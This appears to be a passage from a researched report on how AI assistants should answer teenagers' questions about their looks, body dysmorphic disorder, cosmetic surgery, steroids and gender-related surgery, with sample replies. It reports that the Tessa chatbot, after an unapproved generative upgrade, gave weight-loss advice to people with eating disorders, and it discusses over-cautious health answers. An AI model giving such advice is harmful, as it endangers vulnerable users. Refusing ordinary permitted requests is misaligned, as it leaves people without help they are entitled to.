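In the Institute's alert test, a 14-year-old with an abusive father told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. The Institute counted the missing alert as a failure, and for most families it would be one. But a real girl in her position might have been safer without an alert if her father had linked the account. Zuromski and colleagues write that research has not adequately addressed how chatbots should recognise when involving a parent could endanger a young person.

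Pressure at home is often less extreme. A father jokes about his daughter's nose, or a mother puts her on a diet or offers to pay for surgery she hasn't asked for. Telling the girl to talk to her parents then sends her back to the person who started the worry. An assistant can avoid this by asking whether there is an adult she feels safe talking to, such as an aunt, a school nurse or her own doctor. A sports coach might also be a good choice, unless the coach is the one pressuring her about her weight.

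If a parent wants the operation and the teenager doesn't, the assistant should tell her that she can say so to the surgeon in private and that her refusal matters. If someone at home is hurting or threatening her, she needs a child protection service or the police more than advice about body image.

OpenAI could reduce the danger from alerts by letting teenagers name a second adult to receive them. A company has no good way to check a claim of abuse, and a girl who is hiding an eating disorder might falsely claim abuse to stop her parents from finding out. Sending the alert to that adult instead would protect a teenager whose claim is true and still get help for one whose claim is false.

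### Can a chat itself help?

Several research teams have built chatbots to improve body image or prevent eating disorders. Most can give only answers that people wrote in advance. The table shows the main results. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder | Waiting list | Concern about weight and shape 0.19 lower after six months |
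| Topity | 1,715 Brazilians aged 13 to 18 | Surveys only | Positive feelings about appearance 0.26 higher after a month |
| KIT, now called JEM | Users in Australia and Canada | None | Better mood and body satisfaction straight after some exercises |
| ED ESSI (Sharp and colleagues) | 60 people aged 16 and over on waiting lists | Information sheets | Fewer eating disorder symptoms over three months |

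These effects are small. A difference of 0.26 would move an average teenager from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 60th.

Topity is the most relevant chatbot because its users were adolescents. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* (Matheson, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes its eight exercises, which teenagers did on Facebook Messenger in five to ten minutes each. The exercises taught them to examine social media pictures critically, challenge unhelpful thoughts and appreciate what their bodies can do. Those who started with the lowest opinion of their looks gained the most.

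However, only 38% of the teenagers assigned to Topity ever opened it, and only about a quarter of all participants answered the survey a month later. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, which works only if the people who left resemble those who stayed in the ways that matter. Teenagers who did more exercises also did not improve more, which is a little surprising if the exercises caused the improvement.

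*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) tested **Tessa** in a longer trial. Women who used the chatbot had about twice the odds of staying free of an eating disorder for six months, compared with women on the waiting list. Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women accepted thinness as an ideal.

KIT has never had a randomised trial. Its developers released it without one because demand for support was so high during the pandemic. In Sharp and Hu's survey of people who used it under its new name, more than half said they had come because they might have an eating disorder. About two-thirds said they intended to seek further support, but the survey couldn't show how many did.

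None of these chatbots treats BDD, scores faces or discusses whether to have surgery. An assistant could offer a teenager exercises like Topity's after declining to rate her photo. The exercises might help and are unlikely to do harm, but she would still need a doctor if she has stopped going to school.

### How Tessa came to give dieting advice

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the American charity that offered Tessa to the public, announced in 2023 that it was closing its telephone helpline, whose staff had recently voted to unionize. NEDA blamed legal liability and growing waiting times, while former workers called the decision anti-union (Fortune, 2023). Tessa remained available, but the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of its creators, said it wasn't an open-ended listener like the helpline.

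Around the end of May, users reported that Tessa was giving advice on losing weight. The psychologist Alexis Conason told it that she hated her body, something her patients often say about their own. She says in KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful* that it soon replied about losing weight in a "healthy and sustainable way". Many health websites give the same advice, but it was dangerous here because the people asking had eating disorders.

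The scripted version of Tessa could not have produced that answer. Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues had deliberately kept Tessa narrow because, she said, "AI isn't ready for this population". But Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had since added a feature that used generative AI to compose new replies. Its chief executive told NPR that NEDA's contract covered this upgrade (WYSU, 2023). NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about it and that she would not have approved it. NEDA took Tessa down, and both organisations apologised (WCBU, 2023). Tessa doesn't appear to have returned to public use.

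The older, scripted version of Tessa could not give diet advice that nobody had written, but it could still respond badly to a user who needed help. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) describes a user who told Tessa that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!"

Sharp, Torous and West conclude that nobody should assume a chatbot's trial results still hold after an upgrade. The version of Tessa that women used in the trial was a different program from the Tessa that Conason used. General assistants change too. A developer that offers body image exercises inside an assistant should therefore either keep their wording fixed or test them again whenever the model changes.

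## What would good answers to typical requests look like?

A good answer gives a teenager useful facts without judging their face or body. It usually includes one question, because the same request can come from a curious teenager or a very unhappy one. Charities and clinics have published plenty of advice on talking to people who keep asking how they look, and much of it applies to an assistant. They wrote it for parents and friends, though, and researchers have tested little of it.

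### What to say to someone who wants reassurance

Most of the advice is to talk about the young person's distress, not the feature they dislike. BDD Foundation's *Help and Advice for Parents* tells parents to acknowledge how upset their child is rather than try to convince the child that they don't look bad, which can lead to arguments. Mind's *How to help someone with body image issues* agrees, and suggests limiting how often to talk about looks. Hastings quotes Hemendinger, who tells her patients and friends that she won't comment on their appearance and then asks how they are feeling.

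KidsHealth's *What Is Body Dysmorphic Disorder?* advises parents not to say "You look fine" or answer the same question over and over. One alternative it suggests is "It sounds like you have a lot of worries popping up today," which an assistant could say to almost anyone. Another suggested reply tells the child that body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) is distorting what they see. An assistant shouldn't copy that reply, because it only makes sense after a diagnosis. Anna Freud's *Supporting children and young people with body dysmorphic disorder (BDD)* warns that telling them they are imagining the flaw won't help and may do harm.

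Reuman writes in a 2012 handout for Massachusetts General Hospital that compliments are normally good for people but can backfire in BDD. Someone with BDD who hears that their hair looks nice today may wonder whether it looked awful every other day. Still, an assistant doesn't need to treat every compliment as dangerous. If a girl asks whether a green dress goes with her red shoes, it can just tell her.

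Criticism can make the worry worse too. A BDD self-help book from Hachette (2025) encourages readers to seek emotional support, but its list of unhelpful conversations includes asking someone to look at the flaw and confirm they can see it. A teenager who asks an assistant for brutal honesty may be doing this.

The BDD Foundation's *Supporting a Friend or Relative with BDD* suggests practising a plain "No, thank you" to requests for reassurance and offering something comforting instead, such as a hug. It also suggests asking how long the effect of the last reassurance lasted, which an assistant can do too.

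There is some evidence for combining a refusal to reassure with support. *How Do I Say This?* (Neal and Radomsky, 2019) reports an experiment in which people did a kitchen task designed to make them worry about safety, then asked a partner for reassurance. Half the partners simply withheld it, as therapists often advise, and the other half gave support that encouraged coping. People found the supportive replies much more helpful, by 1.22 standard deviations. They also asked for reassurance a little less often, but that difference could be chance. The findings may not apply to worries about appearance, which are quite different from worries about kitchen safety.

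*Maternal Accommodation of Adolescent Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Hogg, Krebs and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest reason for doubt. It studied 131 adolescents with BDD at a London clinic. Every mother accommodated the disorder in some way, most often by reassuring her child or helping them avoid things. But among the 76 adolescents with results after cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), those whose mothers had accommodated more did no worse. Hogg and colleagues suggest that reassurance may not bring even temporary relief in BDD, and that some adolescents may ask for it to confirm their low opinion of themselves. They warn against assuming that what helps in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) will help in BDD.

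This doesn't show that reassurance is harmless, because many of the mothers gave less of it during treatment, which could have hidden its effect. Declining to give an opinion on a teenager's looks is still a sensible default, but it rests mainly on clinical experience, and there is less evidence for it than the charities' agreement suggests.

Parents find the advice hard to follow. For *Understanding the experience of relational accommodation for caregivers*, Fallah, Hale and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight mothers of adults with BDD. The mothers knew the clinical guidance but often gave in when their child was distressed. One had bought products for her sobbing daughter. Consistency should be easier for an assistant, as long as its developer hasn't trained it to please the user.

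Researchers disagree about how strictly chatbots should limit reassurance. Barkhuff suggests designing them to refuse repeated questions and to pause conversations that have gone on for hours. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tests chatbots with simulated users who have OCD, and looks for replies that gently limit reassurance and encourage the user to tolerate some uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on over-cautious health answers, accepts that people with OCD shouldn't use chatbots for reassurance. But it argues that they will anyway, often without knowing they have a disorder or being able to get therapy, so developers have to make the answers better. An assistant can respect both concerns by answering factual questions about noses but declining to judge how the user's nose looks.

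### A 14-year-old uploads a photo and wants a score out of ten

The assistant has the girl's age and one photo, but it can't tell from them whether she is playing a game with friends or has been crying in the bathroom. The most useful question to ask her is what made her want a score today.

It should not give her one, but it should be honest about why. Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, compared ratings of 102 faces by Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok with those of 2,513 people. The AI models gave higher scores in a narrower range, so a 7 from a chatbot is not a 7 from a person. But they put the faces in much the same order as people did. An assistant that told the girl its score would be random would therefore be misleading her. (The researchers work for Qoves, a company that sells beauty advice.)

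A better reason is that a score, low or high, wouldn't help her. It would also hide how much people disagree, since Grandas and colleagues cite estimates that about 40% of the variation in attractiveness ratings comes from individual taste.

> I don't score anyone's face. People disagree a lot about looks, and getting one score tends to make you want another. I'm happy to help with hair, clothes or skin care if you'd like. Did something happen today that made you want a score?

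The reply doesn't describe her face, even to flatter her. It also shouldn't recommend a fringe to "balance" her forehead, because that implies a rating. When Sheen and colleagues tested chatbots with invented children who disliked their bodies, one chatbot answered that bodies come in all shapes and sizes and that there is beauty in diversity. That is kind and true, but a girl who has just asked about her own face may hear it as a polite way of calling her ugly.

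She doesn't need a referral yet. If she says all her friends are doing it, the assistant can move on to talking about hair. If classmates have been ranking girls' faces, she may want help telling a teacher or parent.

**If this is her tenth request that day,** the repetition is itself important information. Repeating the same refusal would be accurate but wouldn't help her. The assistant should mention that she keeps asking and ask about the worry behind it.

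> You've asked about your face ten times today, so it sounds as if the worry keeps coming back. I'm not going to rate your face, because I don't think my answer would ease the worry for long. How much of today has this taken up? If it's been hours, or it's making you avoid school or friends, I think it would help to tell your mum, your dad or another adult you trust, and ask them to help you see a doctor. I can help you work out what to say.

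The assistant shouldn't ask for a clearer picture, because that would encourage her to check her face again and give the company another photo of her. The BDD Foundation notes concerns that companies could one day use such photos, along with what users confess about their insecurities, to target them with advertisements for cosmetic procedures.

Clinicians might still disagree about what to do if she asks an eleventh time. Under Barkhuff's suggestion, the assistant would stop answering the question. The BDD Foundation advises relatives to withdraw reassurance gradually and by agreement, because a sudden change can feel like punishment. But an assistant that has never scored her face has no reassurance to withdraw, so it can refuse every time and keep talking with her about everything else.

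### A 16-year-old wants help persuading his parents to pay for nose surgery

He writes that he has thought about his nose for hours every day since last year. This is well over the hour a day that NICE treats as excessive, so the assistant has good reason to suspect BDD, though it can't diagnose him. Raising Children Network's *What is body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) or body dysmorphia?* lists searching online for procedures as a possible sign of the disorder, but anyone thinking about surgery would do that.

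He has already said how long he spends worrying, so the assistant should ask what the worry stops him from doing. If he has missed school or stopped seeing friends because of it, he needs help soon, regardless of how his nose looks.

The assistant should not write a persuasive letter for him. The BDD Foundation advises relatives not to help look for surgery or offer to pay for it, and tells parents to pick a calm moment to discuss how procedures might reinforce the worry. A polished letter could also hide how many hours a day he spends on this, which is the most important fact for his parents to know.

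> That sounds exhausting. I don't want to help you argue for surgery yet, because people who worry about their looks for hours a day often still do after an operation. I can't tell whether that would happen to you, but a doctor can help you find out, and seeing one doesn't rule out surgery later. I could help you tell your parents how much time this takes up and ask them to book an appointment. Has it stopped you from going to school or seeing people?

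The reply leaves out prices, surgeons' names and before-and-after pictures, and doesn't say whether his nose is big. The assistant should explain what the operation involves if he asks, and answer truthfully if he asks whether it suspects a disorder. He should see his GP or paediatrician first.

Reasonable evidence suggests that surgery seldom cures BDD, although most of it comes from adults. Refusing to write the letter is more of a judgement call. Someone who puts more weight on autonomy could fairly object that persuading his parents isn't the same as having surgery, since they and a surgeon can still say no. A possible compromise is to help him write a letter that includes both his reasons and the number of hours he spends worrying, so that his parents have what they need to respond well.

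**If he thinks about his nose only now and then,** and has wanted the bump removed for two years, the assistant can help him talk to his parents, as he asked. *Cosmetic Surgery in Teens* considers a teenager who wants a straight nose a better candidate than one who expects it to make him popular, because surgery can achieve only the first goal. It also expects him to be willing to change his sports plans for six to eight weeks. The assistant could help him explain what he wants changed and why, and prepare for his parents' objections. It should include the risks, since a case that omits them will fail at the first consultation.

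### A 17-year-old with back pain asks about breast reduction

The main risk here is that the assistant will be too cautious. The girl has a physical complaint that surgery often relieves, and she may have put up with it for years. The assistant should explain what the operation involves, as it would for knee or hernia surgery.

In a breast reduction, a surgeon removes breast tissue and skin and reshapes the rest, usually under general anaesthetic. The operation leaves permanent scars and may make breastfeeding difficult. The assistant should tell a girl who asks about it of the breastfeeding risk, even if it seems remote to her now, because she can't reverse the operation if she later wants children.

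If a girl asks about breast reduction, the assistant should ask whether her breasts have stopped growing. Surgeons usually wait until they have, so her answer affects how soon she is likely to have surgery. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Briefing Paper* says that American insurers often pay when the operation relieves physical symptoms, although coverage varies widely. A girl who assumes her family can't afford it may want to know this.

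She should first see her own doctor, who can check for other causes of the pain and refer her. If she is in the United States, the assistant should suggest looking for a surgeon certified by the American Board of Plastic Surgery. According to *Cosmetic Surgery in Teens*, state laws let any licensed physician use the title "plastic surgeon", even without training in surgery.

The answer should leave out body-image warnings, helplines and opinions about what size would suit her. It also shouldn't tell her to lose weight first, because only a doctor who has examined her can judge whether she should. Nothing she has said suggests BDD, so the assistant has no reason to ask how often she looks in the mirror.

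This answer has better evidence than the others, though the studies are weak. Doctors could disagree about when to operate on a younger girl who is in severe pain and whose breasts are still growing. Operating early may mean a second operation, while waiting means more months of pain.

**If she has no pain but hates the comments she gets at school,** the assistant should still describe the operation. It should also ask about the comments, because an adult at school may be able to stop them and surgery may not. It should tell her that an insurer is less likely to pay. Her wish may be reasonable, but she doesn't have the strongest reason for the operation, which is to relieve physical symptoms.

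### A 15-year-old boy asks about muscle-building drugs

When a boy asks whether steroids work, the assistant should say that they do. He probably knows it already, and an assistant that denies it will immediately lose his trust. It should also ask whether he is already taking anything. If he is, he needs medical care; otherwise, the aim is to keep him from starting.

> Steroids do build muscle, but I won't help you choose or use them. At 15, they can stop your bones growing before you reach full height. They can also stop your body making its own testosterone and make you grow breast tissue. You can't be sure what's in something you buy online, either. You can put on a lot of muscle at your age through training, food and sleep. Are you already taking anything? I won't lecture you if you are.

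The assistant should leave out product names, doses, schedules and ways to avoid a drug test. It also shouldn't compare drugs by risk, because a 15-year-old could read "less dangerous" as a recommendation. If he sends a photo and asks whether his arms are too small, it should decline to judge them, as it declined to score the girl's face. Healthy Male's *What should I do if I think someone has body dysmorphia?* similarly advises relatives not to help the person examine the supposed problem or respond to requests for reassurance.

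If he says no, the assistant should find out how much he trains before it offers a programme, because a boy who trains three times a week needs the opposite advice from one who trains three hours a day. A boy who panics when he misses a session should see a doctor rather than get a better plan. For most boys, a coach or PE teacher is enough.

**If he is already injecting,** he needs to see a doctor this week, even if he feels well. The assistant should tell him to get emergency help for chest pain, trouble breathing, or fever with a hot, spreading swelling where he injects. It should also tell him never to share needles or vials, and to ask the doctor how to stop safely. It should encourage him to tell a parent and shouldn't promise secrecy.

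Informed people disagree about whether an assistant should also direct a 15-year-old to a needle service. Supporters of harm reduction would say it should, because an infection from a dirty needle could harm him before anyone persuades him to stop. Others would see this as helping a child take a dangerous drug. Sending him to a doctor or a young people's drug service seems best, since staff can meet him, assess his safety and decide whether to give him injecting equipment. No study shows that this works better when the referral comes from a chatbot.

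### A 16-year-old with gender dysphoria asks what chest surgery involves

If a teenager asks what chest surgery involves, the assistant should describe the operation rather than advise on whether to have it. In this context, the surgeon usually removes most of the breast tissue, reshapes the chest and often moves the nipples. The operation requires a general anaesthetic and several weeks of recovery, and it leaves scars. It is permanent, can reduce feeling in the chest and usually makes breastfeeding difficult or impossible.

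The assistant should then ask which country or state the teenager lives in, because in some places the operation is illegal at 16 or no public service offers it, while in others a surgeon may consider it after a long assessment. The assistant should also say that medical bodies disagree about whether minors should have it. A teenager who hears about this disagreement from only one side will get a distorted account of it.

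The assistant should not judge whether the teenager is really transgender, push for or against surgery, or explain how to get around an age limit. It also shouldn't ask about body dysmorphic disorder just because the question is about a body part.

The best person to see is the teenager's own doctor or a clinician who works with adolescents with gender dysphoria. The assistant can suggest talking to a trusted adult, but it shouldn't assume that the teenager's parents know or would react safely.

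People will disagree about this answer more than any of the others. Those who think no minor should have the operation may object that a calm description makes it seem routine, while those who think delay is harmful may object that mentioning the dispute adds to the teenager's distress. Nobody appears to have studied how a chatbot's description affects adolescents. Giving both the facts and the disagreement is a judgement, based on the view that a 16-year-old can understand them.

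**If the teenager adds that they can't go on living with their chest,** the assistant should ask directly whether they are thinking about killing themselves and whether they are in danger now, before it describes surgery. If they are in danger, they need the emergency number and an adult with them. If not, they still need to talk to someone today. IOCDF's *What is BDD?* (2025) lists the 988 Lifeline in the United States and text services in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Ireland. The assistant should name one that works where the teenager lives, then return to the original question afterwards. It should do the same if any of the other teenagers in this section writes something similar.

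### A user of unknown age asks about Botox

A 45-year-old or a 14-year-old could ask, "Does Botox hurt and how long does it last?" A short factual answer is safe for both, so the assistant can give it before knowing the user's age. Age is the most useful thing to ask about, but the assistant should ask after answering, when the user has less reason to lie.

> It feels like a few quick pinpricks. Botox relaxes the muscles that make lines when you frown or squint, and it usually wears off after three or four months. It can cause temporary bruising, headaches or a drooping eyelid. In England it's illegal to give it to anyone under 18 for cosmetic reasons, even if their parents agree, and other places have different rules. If you tell me roughly how old you are and where you live, I can be more specific.

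The reply doesn't suggest a first treatment, recommend a clinic or assume that the user has decided. An adult who wants a suggestion or recommendation can ask for it in the next message. The reply should also warn against self-injection or buying the product online if the user mentions either. An adult should see a qualified medical professional, and an adolescent should talk to a parent or their doctor.

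Some users will have heard that starting Botox young prevents wrinkles. The assistant can tell a 15-year-old who asks about this that she has no wrinkles to treat, without settling what Botox does for a 28-year-old. According to Plastic Surgery Practice, a large majority of board-certified plastic surgeons advise against cosmetic Botox and fillers for teenagers, and using them early to prevent wrinkles ("prejuvenation") has no scientific basis. The surgeons' advice is professional opinion, not a trial result.

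**If the user wants a treatment done before the school dance on Friday,** they are probably under 18. The user could be a teacher, but a teacher would lose little if the assistant took more care. The assistant should still give facts about treatments but stop helping the user choose one, and it should ask what they hope will look different on Friday. If the user is worried about a spot or a remark about their forehead, the assistant can help with make-up or with what to say to the person who made the remark.

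Some child-safety campaigners would go further and have the assistant treat every user as a child until they prove they are an adult. That would change this reply very little, because it already suits a 14-year-old. The policy would matter more to an adult who then asked how to choose between two clinics.
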